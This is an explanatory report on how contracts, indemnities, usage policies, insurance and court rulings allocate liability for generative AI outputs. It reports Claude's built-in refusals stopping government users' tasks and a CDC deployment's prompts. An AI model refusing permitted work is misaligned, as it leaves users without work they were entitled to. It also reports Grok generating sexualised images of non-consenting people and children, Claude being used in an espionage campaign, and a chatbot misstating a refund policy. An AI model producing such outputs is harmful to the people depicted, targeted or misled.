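| Exclusion of consequential loss | "Neither party will compensate the other for lost profits or other indirect losses." | The injured party bears the knock-on losses. |

To recover money under a warranty, the shop has to show that the provider broke a promise. An indemnity can pay even if the provider did nothing wrong, but usually only when an outsider brings a claim of a type listed in the contract. If the chatbot's mistake only costs the shop sales, there is no outside claim, so the indemnity doesn't apply.

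### What ordinary users agree to

The largest study of these terms is *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, by two American law professors (Newman and Sawicki, 2026). It covers 86 products, drawn from a venture-capital firm's list of the fifty most visited generative AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. The professors excluded products that had closed, relied on private contracts or sold cloud infrastructure. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two of them read and coded each set by hand, and the professors resolved any disagreements.

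| Term | Products (of 86) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 | 97.7% |
| Excludes whole categories of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| Allows one side to change the terms without the other's consent | 83 | 96.5% |
| Requires the user to indemnify the provider | 75 | 87.2% |
| Purports to void negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Fixes or caps damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Requires arbitration | 47 | 54.7% |
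| Indemnifies the user for infringing outputs | 2 | 2.3% |

Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot are the two products that protect ordinary users against copyright claims over outputs. OpenAI attracted favourable headlines in 2023 for promising to cover copyright claims against its customers, but Newman and Sawicki point out that the promise extends only to enterprise customers and users of its developer interface.

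The caps are low. Seven products cap damages at a fixed sum between $50 and $500. Another 24 limit damages to what the user paid, which is nothing for a free account, and 41 combine the two methods. Adobe Firefly's limit, for example, is $100 or the user's payments over the previous three months, whichever is greater. These limits might also change after a user signs up, because 76 products expressly let the provider, but not the user, rewrite the terms. In 47 cases the provider doesn't have to give meaningful notice.

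The indemnities users give are broad. Of the 75 products that require one, 64 make it payable when the user breaches the terms and 60 when a claim arises from use of the service generally. Only ten mention AI output by name, but a lawsuit over an output could easily count as arising from use. Users of 36 products must also promise that their use won't infringe anyone's rights. They can't be sure of keeping that promise, because nobody knows in advance what the model will write, and copyright law can hold people liable for unintentional copying.

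Newman and Sawicki calculate that ten infringing outputs could lead to a $300,000 verdict against a provider, which could then demand the money from the user, because American law allows damages of up to $30,000 per work even for innocent infringement. A company has little to gain by bankrupting its customers, but Newman and Sawicki respond that the recording industry sued individual file-sharers anyway, and that if a provider went bankrupt, its trustee might have a duty to pursue former users. So far, this is an argument about what could happen, and users face a small chance of a ruinous bill rather than a routine expense.

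Some of the terms are less harsh on users. Mandatory arbitration is less common than in a comparable survey of online terms in other industries, where 66% required it, and 31 of the generative AI products let users go to a small-claims court. Terms that allocate the costs of a dispute mostly split them. Some of the harsher terms may be unenforceable, since courts don't uphold every disclaimer, but an unenforceable term can still discourage someone who believes it.

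Earlier, smaller studies found much the same. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, examined 13 services between January and March 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. According to their summary table, ten services made the user responsible for copyright infringement. The table lists no answer for the other three. Midjourney, an image generator, warned users who knowingly infringed that "we're going to come find you and collect that money from you".

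Edwards and colleagues argue that generative AI providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, as social media companies do. That claim is weaker for generative AI, because a social network distributes what its users wrote, whereas a chatbot's provider trained the model that generated the text.

*Terms of (Ab)Use*, a study by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, compared the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. All six made users responsible for outputs, and none gave any assurance about accuracy or performance. Paying customers got the same terms as free ones. The terms listed forbidden content but didn't clearly describe what the service does or what it is suitable for, so a dissatisfied customer would struggle to show that it had fallen short. The terms of every service except DeepSeek acknowledged the consumer's local law, which may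 give European users rights that the contract leaves out.

### Copyright indemnities for businesses

Newman and Sawicki left out most products sold mainly to large companies, and those customers get better terms. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promise to defend business customers against certain claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, cover customers of its developer interface and of ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover paid use by businesses and extend to claims about the data Anthropic used for training. Google Cloud's published list of covered services includes generally available versions of its Gemini, Imagen and Veo models. Law Insider, a website that collects contract wording, reproduces some of Google's conditions in its *Generated Output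 Clause Samples*. Microsoft's promise covers its Copilot assistants and the Azure OpenAI Service, which businesses use to build their own products on OpenAI's models.

| Provider | Condition about safeguards | Some other exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | On services the customer can configure, the customer must have adopted a list of required measures | Attempts to generate infringing material |
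| OpenAI | No cover if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant filters, citations or safety features | Modified outputs, trademark claims, beta services |
| Google | No cover if the customer disregards, disables or circumvents filters, citations or instructions | Trademark claims, use after a rights holder complains |
| Anthropic | No specific filter condition, but no cover for claims arising from a breach of the agreement | Claims arising from modified outputs, the customer's inputs, patents or trademarks |

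Small differences in an indemnity's wording can change who bears the loss when a customer edits the output. A shop might have an employee edit each product description before publishing it. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply where the output "was modified", so on a literal reading the shop could lose its cover for a whole description by editing one sentence. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that it arises from the modification, so the shop has a better argument that Anthropic should still pay if the infringing passage was already in the model's draft.

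OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also refuse cover when the customer knew or should have known that the output infringed or was likely to. This exclusion is reasonable when someone asks for the text of a famous novel, but it is harder to apply when an employee receives a catalogue description and doesn't know that it closely resembles a competitor's.

None of these indemnities covers a defamatory reply, discriminatory advice or a false statement about returns. The shop may have to indemnify the provider against such claims. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers requires the customer to cover claims related to the applications it builds. If a shopper sued OpenAI over the furniture shop's chatbot, OpenAI could require the shop to cover the claim. Anthropic's requirement is narrower, and its customers cover claims about their inputs and about uses that break its rules.

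Smaller vendors may not offer any protection for outputs. The software company IPsoft, for example, expressly excludes claims that outputs infringe from its indemnity. Only 33% of AI vendors offered an intellectual property indemnity as standard, according to a March 2025 finding that the research-summary website State of AI attributes to the contract-data firm TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre. That figure is second-hand and may be out of date, but it suggests that buyers shouldn't assume every supplier matches the four large ones.

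### How Microsoft ties its indemnity to filters

Microsoft sets the most detailed conditions of the four. Customers of a Copilot with fixed safety systems have no settings to configure. A business that builds its own chatbot on the Azure OpenAI Service can change the instructions and some of the filters, so Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what the business must do to stay covered.

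Every such product needs a standing instruction that tells the model to avoid copyright infringement. The customer must also test its product for reproduction of other people's content and deal with any significant, continuing problem. The customer must keep a report of the results and fixes, and give it to Microsoft if the customer makes a claim.

Further requirements depend on the use. If the product writes open-ended text, such as articles or marketing copy, the customer must set two filters to block, one for known protected text and one for jailbreak attempts. For code, the jailbreak filter must also block, but the protected-material filter can either block a match or label it with the code's licence. A customer that chooses labels must comply with the cited licence for any code that leads to a claim. Image generation needs no additional filters. Under a separate rule for GitHub's coding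 tools, the customer must either block suggestions that duplicate existing code or comply with the licences cited.

Azure customers can let text reach the user while the filter is still checking it, which makes the chatbot feel faster. Since May 2024, Microsoft's commitment hasn't covered text that the filter flags as protected after the user has received it. Code flagged after delivery is covered only if the customer complies with the cited licence.

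When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing service, customers generally have six months to adopt it, but requirements for a new service or model can apply from launch. A customer that makes a claim must show that it met every relevant requirement. In practice, it needs records of its filter settings and instructions from the time of the output, which may be years before the lawsuit.

Suppose the furniture shop uses the service to write product descriptions, keeps both filters on and completes the tests, but the protected-text filter misses a paragraph copied from a rival's catalogue. If the shop has met the other conditions, Microsoft defends it and pays. If the shop had switched off the filter because it kept blocking legitimate descriptions, it would have to pay for its own defence, even if the filter would have missed the paragraph anyway. Customers therefore have a reason to keep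 the filter on even when it blocks too much.

Critics have questioned how often the commitment would pay. Directions on Microsoft (2023), which analyses the company's products and licensing, quoted one of its analysts as warning that a clause might work as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft. The clause requires customers to use the safety systems and not to attempt to generate infringing material, including by supplying inputs they have no right to use. An employee who pastes in a supplier's brochure may not know who owns the text. The published list partly addresses the criticism because customers can check which filters they need, but there can still be disputes about what an employee was attempting to do.

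### A $1.5 million loss

Suppose the furniture shop has grown into a chain that pays its provider $200,000 a year. The contract resembles Anthropic's: it caps the provider's liability at twelve months' fees and bars recovery of consequential losses. The chatbot tells thousands of customers that they have 30 days to return their purchases. The chain decides to honour the promise, which costs it $300,000 in refunds and unsaleable furniture. Newspapers report the story, and cancelled orders cost the chain another $1.2 million in profit.

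The chain first has to show that the provider broke a promise. Anthropic's terms disclaim any warranty that outputs are accurate and make the customer responsible for evaluating them. A wrong answer alone would probably not be a breach, so the chain would recover nothing.

Suppose it can prove a breach, perhaps because the provider had separately promised in writing that the chatbot would use only the chain's returns page. The exclusion of consequential losses removes the $1.2 million in lost profit. That leaves $300,000, but the cap reduces it to $200,000. In general, if D is the direct loss and C the cap, then after a breach

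recovery = the smaller of D and C

If the $1.5 million were instead a court judgment for copyright infringement, the provider would pay all of it unless an exclusion applied, because the cap in these terms does not apply to the indemnity.

| Cause of the $1.5 million loss | Provider pays | Chain bears |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, no broken promise | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Wrong answers, broken promise | $200,000 | $1.3 million |
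| Copyright judgment, indemnity applies | $1.5 million | $0 |
| Copyright judgment, an exclusion applies | $0 | $1.5 million |

A large customer might negotiate a higher cap, but that alone may not help much. If the cap were $1 million and the exclusion stayed, the chain would recover only its $300,000 of direct losses. Removing only the exclusion would leave the recovery at $200,000, while changing both would raise it to $1 million. The two sides would probably also argue about which losses are direct, since the provider could say that the chain chose to honour the promise.

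### Clauses that public buyers ask for

Governments buy enough software to propose terms of their own. In July 2025 an American executive order told federal agencies to include "unbiased AI" terms in new contracts for large language models. The models must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, including by acknowledging uncertainty, and must not favour ideological positions. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays for taking the system out of service.

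This reverses the usual commercial arrangement, in which the provider disclaims accuracy. But the order sets no error rate, and every current model makes some false statements, so an agency would struggle to say how many amount to a breach. People also disagree about what counts as ideological. Guidance the White House budget office issued in December 2025 relies largely on documents and complaints. Agencies are to obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy and information about the model, and users need a way to report outputs that break the principles.

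The European Union's voluntary model clauses for public buyers of AI make the supplier's obligations easier to measure. The version for high-risk systems, updated in 2025, commits the supplier to accuracy levels that the parties write into an annex. For instance, a city could require an assistant to answer 97% of a fixed set of questions about benefits correctly. However, the clauses leave liability to the main contract. If that contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, the clearer requirement may not increase the amount the city can recover when the supplier fails to meet it.

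### What insurers exclude and what they sell

The chain could ask an insurer to cover the $1.3 million it can't recover from the provider. Many businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays for claims of injury and property damage and for some claims of defamation or of copying in advertisements. Generative models can lead to several of these kinds of claims, and older policies often didn't mention AI.

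In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broader version removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for the group of claims that includes defamation and copying in advertisements. Each insurer decides whether to add them, so two businesses with similar chatbots may have different cover. The chain should check for an exclusion at every renewal. General liability insurance wouldn't normally cover the chain's largest loss, the cancelled orders, even without an exclusion, because nobody sued over them.

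Some insurers sell policies for AI errors. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered cover for AI that underperforms, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's policy pays only if the system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A single mistake isn't enough, and a business whose chatbot had always been wrong 5% of the time would bear the cost of those errors itself.

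Such a policy requires the system's performance to be measured before coverage starts, so an insurer may refuse to cover a system it can't test, or may charge more for one that performs poorly. Insurers also have little history to use in calculating premiums. If many customers use the same model, one faulty update could lead to claims from all of them at once, and insurers generally find such losses hard to absorb.

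### Does paying for harm make a party more careful?

A common argument for making one party bear a loss is that it will then try harder to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs $100,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of the chain's $1.5 million loss from 10% to 2%. It saves an average of $120,000 a year (0.08 × $1.5 million), so it is worth buying. Because the provider's liability is capped at $200,000, the provider saves at most $16,000 a year (0.08 × $200,000) and has no financial reason to pay for the safeguard for this customer alone. The chain bears the other $1.3 million and saves $104,000 a year, slightly more than the safeguard costs.

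The chain can act on that incentive by buying a filter or having its software look up the returns period, but it can't retrain the provider's model. If only the provider can make a change, the chain would have to pay the provider to do it. The provider has more to gain from a safeguard that protects many customers. With ten customers like the chain, a single $100,000 safeguard would save the provider up to $160,000 despite the cap. Providers also risk damage to their reputation, which contracts don't cap.

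The argument is much weaker for ordinary users. Newman and Sawicki cite a large study in which only 0.2% of internet users opened the terms, and people can't respond to a liability they have never heard of. Even a user who reads all the terms can't inspect the model or its training data. The threat of liability may still deter someone who deliberately asks for a copy of a protected work, and Midjourney aimed its warning at users who infringe knowingly.

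Microsoft's commitment offers some support for the argument, since the company accepted the cost of copyright claims and required its customers to use filters, run tests and keep records. But it might have recommended the same measures anyway, and the conditions limit how often it has to pay. A proper test would compare how much copied text reached users before and after the commitment, but Microsoft's list of requirements doesn't include those figures.

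Full protection can also make the protected party less careful, which is one reason indemnities and insurance policies come with conditions. Conditions work best when they are tied directly to the harm. A customer can satisfy Microsoft's requirement for a standing instruction even if the model often ignores that instruction. The testing requirement is more useful because the customer has to look at what its product writes and fix any significant copying it finds.

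## Do contractual limits on use restrain what people generate?

An acceptable use policy is meant to prevent damage, whereas indemnities and liability caps divide the cost of it. The provider reserves the right to cut off any customer who breaks the policy.

### What the terms forbid

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) compares the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between 2023 and early 2025. All four prohibited illegal activity, harassment, invasions of privacy and content that harms children, and restricted impersonation and sexual material. OpenAI and Anthropic also banned political campaigning and academic cheating. Many providers forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, a rule that protects the provider's business more than the public.

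A contract can forbid a purpose, such as fraud, even where a filter can't tell a criminal's request from an honest one. But some terms have no technical control behind them. The policies restricted tailored medical, legal and financial advice, for example by requiring a qualified professional to review it, but Henderson and Lemley found that the models gave such advice when users asked. A customer who hadn't read the policy would have had no reason to think the advice was restricted.

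### Licences for models that anyone can download

Licences for open-weight models often contain similar promises. The 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 language model prohibits a list of high-risk uses, and Meta cited that policy when the US government asked how to prevent harm from openly available models.

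Use limits are much harder to enforce on a model that people run on their own computers than on a hosted service. The developer can't see what people generate, so it learns of a breach only if the output surfaces. It has no account to close, and users can train away the model's refusals. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

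Some laws nevertheless rely on these licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden labels in generated content and to make their licensees keep the labelling function. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed this function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation makes continued use unlawful under the Act, but it doesn't delete the licensee's copy of the model.

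### Why a lawsuit might fail

Software companies usually enforce their licences through copyright. The licence permits copying on certain conditions, so someone who breaks a condition is copying without permission and infringes the copyright. This works only if the company owns a copyright in the copied material. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies probably own no copyright in their models' outputs or parameters.

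American copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, and concluded that the machine, not the user, determines how to carry them out. Providers have an even weaker claim to copyright in the outputs than users, since they didn't write the prompt. Most also disclaim any rights they have or assign those rights to the customer.

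A similar argument applies to a model's parameters. Training software computes these billions of numbers, and nobody chooses them individually. The parameters also work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright law doesn't protect procedures. Developers do choose the training data and methods, so a court might find more human authorship in a model than in one of its replies. Henderson and Lemley think those choices are too remote from the individual numbers.

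A company can sue for breach of contract without owning a copyright, but it then faces other obstacles:

- The user must have agreed to the terms, which is doubtful when they appear only somewhere on a web page.
- A contract binds only the people who made it. If the furniture shop posts a generated picture and a stranger uses it to train a rival model, the stranger has broken no promise.
- Federal copyright law can override claims under state contract law. Courts in some parts of the United States refuse to enforce a term that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect.
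- Competition law may invalidate terms that stop customers from building rival products. Henderson and Lemley expect these terms to fare worse in court than bans on harmful use.

A provider that sued a user for breaking its terms and won might still recover little, because contract damages normally compensate the party that sues, and the victim of a fake intimate image is usually someone else.

Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear breaches such as people using Stable Diffusion models to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue companies that had adapted open models for this purpose.

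A December 2024 case came closer. Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI Service and make harmful images. But Microsoft relied mainly on laws against computer fraud, racketeering and similar wrongs, so the case does little to show whether an acceptable use policy is enforceable by itself.

Companies may have brought few lawsuits because they don't want to sue their own users or find it cheaper to close accounts, so the shortage doesn't prove that such suits would fail. Henderson and Lemley accept that cost plays a part, but point out that these companies are among the largest in the world. They also see advantages in weak enforcement, because broad terms can discourage legitimate research and competition. Midjourney's threat to "come find" infringing users appeared in its terms while researchers were studying whether image models copy protected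 works, and the company removed it after the researchers complained. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses to ban.

### Closing accounts without a court

The provider of a hosted model can enforce its terms without going to court, whatever the status of its copyright, because it can stop serving the customer. In January 2024, for instance, OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot that imitated the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because its usage policy forbade political campaigning.

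Bans depend on monitoring, and monitoring an account over time can be far more accurate than judging one exchange. Suppose the filter that catches 95% of forbidden exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others screens a million exchanges, 1,000 from each of 1,000 accounts. Ten of the accounts make ten forbidden requests each, and the provider reviews any account that reaches a set number of flags.

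| Flags needed for a review | Misusers reviewed (of 10) | Innocent accounts reviewed, on average (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 390 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.2 |

The calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, but in practice they cluster in certain accounts. A toxicologist or a security tester may trigger the same filter every day, so someone still has to review the account before closing it. A person who makes a single forbidden request never reaches the threshold, and a careful group can spread its requests over many accounts. Monitoring also requires the provider to examine conversations that customers may consider confidential.

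Providers' own reports show that banning accounts can cut off misuse, but sometimes only after it has done harm. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and closed the group's accounts as it found them over the next ten days. By then the group had broken into a few of its targets.

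In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaching its terms by using Claude's outputs to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A ban may stop someone who has one account and a passing interest in misuse, but banning a single account does little to hinder an organisation that can open thousands.

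These reports can't show how much bans reduce misuse overall. A provider knows how many accounts it closed, but not how many people obeyed the policy because they feared a ban, or how many banned users moved to an open-weight model.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, a chatbot from X's parent company xAI, would undress people in photographs. They could reply to someone's picture with a request to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Many of those pictured were women who had not consented, and some were children.

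xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation of children. The product permitted much of what those terms seemed to forbid, though the wording also left a gap, since a picture of an adult in a bikini is not necessarily pornographic. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, initially threatened the users. He wrote in early January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

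The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the eleven days from December 29. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. Its definition included people in swimwear or underwear, and the group didn't establish how many images were edits of real photographs or whether the people in them had agreed. The New York Times used a different method over a nine-day period and estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Both estimates are far more images than a company could deal with by pursuing users one at a time.

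X then added technical limits. On January 9, it allowed only paying subscribers to generate images through replies. Five days later, it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer let anyone, including paying subscribers, edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that X would block such images where they were illegal.

The limits worked where X applied them, but X did not apply them everywhere. Reuters reported that far fewer sexualised images were appearing publicly, and then had its reporters test the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues. In many cases they told it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Rival chatbots refused the same requests.

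The prohibition on pornographic likenesses had been in force throughout, so the written terms alone evidently did not stop people from generating them in large numbers. The terms may still have deterred some users, but nobody can count those who read the policy and decided against it. It is also hard to attribute the later fall in public images to the technical limits alone, because regulators in several countries were threatening action at the same time, and the restriction to subscribers meant that X held payment details for anyone who continued.

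The European Union has since amended its AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps and tools for generating sexual images of children, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. Unlike an acceptable use policy, it doesn't depend on a company's willingness to enforce its own terms.

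### The Pentagon's contracts

Anthropic had a dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), a customer it could not monitor. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the dispute, describes the restrictions in detail.

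Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A monitoring component scored each prompt for risk, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

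In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

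The government answered that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military operates, and that no vendor should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael also objected to how exceptions would work. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said that officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. That would be a serious drawback during an operation, although Anthropic considered its offer of exceptions a concession.

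On February 27, after Anthropic refused a final demand, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He had also threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That threat is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was dangerous to use.

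### OpenAI's alternative

Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an article by a procurement law specialist, compares it with Anthropic's position. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and referred to existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons instead of adding its own prohibitions. For enforcement, it relied on what it calls its safety stack, in which the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI can monitor use and update the classifiers, and employees with security clearance stay involved.

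| | Anthropic's existing arrangement | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed uses | The usage policy prohibits two of them outright | Permitted if lawful, with references to existing law and policy |
| Where the model runs | Systems run by the Pentagon or its contractors | Cloud only |
| What the company can see | No prompts and no risk scores | Enough to verify its limits, according to OpenAI |
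| What the company can block | Nothing after installation, beyond what training makes the model refuse | Requests that its classifiers detect, according to OpenAI |

Anthropic therefore had stricter wording than OpenAI but almost no way to check compliance. OpenAI, if its description is accurate, could stop a forbidden use as it happened. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press.

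OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had been "rushed". On March 2, after public criticism and a user boycott, he announced new wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable law. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using the service.

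Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the amendment. The reference to applicable law seems to leave the government to interpret the prohibition, and the word "intentionally" narrows it. Suppose an analyst asks for everyone in contact with a foreign suspect and the answer includes fifty Americans. The Pentagon could argue that the surveillance of those Americans was incidental and that the clause therefore did not apply.

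Her larger objection is that a contract gives a supplier little power while the government is using the product. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Many AI deals reportedly use a more flexible agreement, in which the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. Those may include a right to terminate, but termination doesn't undo what has already happened. The Washington Post reported that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

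Tillipman considers the safety stack potentially the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's deal, because it can block a use in real time. But the published terms don't settle what happens if it blocks a lawful use. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase that could cover technical refusals as well as contract terms. A draft clause from the agency that handles much civilian purchasing would go further by forbidding AI systems to refuse work because of the supplier's policies.

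Altman's remarks to employees suggest that OpenAI's control depends on the government's willingness to tolerate its safeguards. He hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and expected at least one competitor to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

Neither arrangement shows how well its limits work. No public record shows whether the contract ever stopped the Pentagon from using Claude in a prohibited way, or whether OpenAI's classifiers have blocked a military request. Most of the relevant use is classified.

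### Two courts on a provider's influence over its model

Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts because the Pentagon had invoked two statutes. It won in California on August 27, 2026, when the district court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court noted that the government no longer claimed Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and that it conceded Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models. On March 4, two days after signing a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a draft contract.

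The D.C. Circuit federal appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. The majority relied on Anthropic's acknowledgement that it builds restrictions into Claude, and on the fact that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. Its finding did not depend on a secret backdoor. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

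The California ruling gives a milder account of such incidents. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

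The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product. The judges also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's opinions.

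Training a model to refuse certain tasks makes a supplier's written prohibition more effective, but under the appeals ruling the same training can count as a reason to exclude the supplier. The ruling concerns one security statute, and the court gave weight to the Pentagon's judgement, so it doesn't mean that ordinary customers can treat refusals as sabotage. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs. An ordinary customer, such as a furniture shop that finds a model won't describe its kitchen knives, would do the same.

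CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

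*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

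## Do courts let providers and deployers disclaim their outputs?

Almost every product Newman and Sawicki examined has a disclaimer in its terms, and some chatbots also display a warning that they can be wrong. Courts have begun to decide how much protection these disclaimers and warnings give, and their answers depend largely on who was harmed and what that person has to prove.

### People who never agreed to the terms

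A contract binds only the people who made it, a rule that English and American lawyers call privity, and this also limits what a disclaimer can do. Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's chatbot who could repair a table, and the chatbot falsely replies that a local carpenter has a conviction for fraud. The customer accepted the shop's terms and the shop accepted the provider's, but the carpenter accepted neither, so neither contract can reduce what the carpenter may claim. If the carpenter wins $50,000 from the provider, the provider may be able to demand the money from the shop under its indemnity, but that is a separate dispute between the two companies.

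A disclaimer can still affect an outsider's claim by serving as a warning. Some claims depend on how a reader understood a statement or whether it was reasonable to rely on it, and a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes is evidence on both points. Copyright infringement doesn't depend on what the reader believed, so the same notice is no defense to a claim that the chatbot copied a song.

### Wrong advice from an airline's chatbot

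In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt paid full fare and applied within a week. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

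Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement, a duty of care, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, like any other page. The linked page did not excuse the airline, because he saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another.

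The airline also relied on its contract with passengers but never produced the clause, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a well-drafted one would have worked. As a small-claims decision, it also doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning still fits the furniture shop closely, because the correct period on the shop's returns page would not excuse the chatbot's promise of 30 days. A prominent warning beside the chat might make it less reasonable to rely on the answer, but the shop would still have difficulty arguing that customers shouldn't believe a chatbot it installed to answer questions about returns.

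### False statements about people and companies

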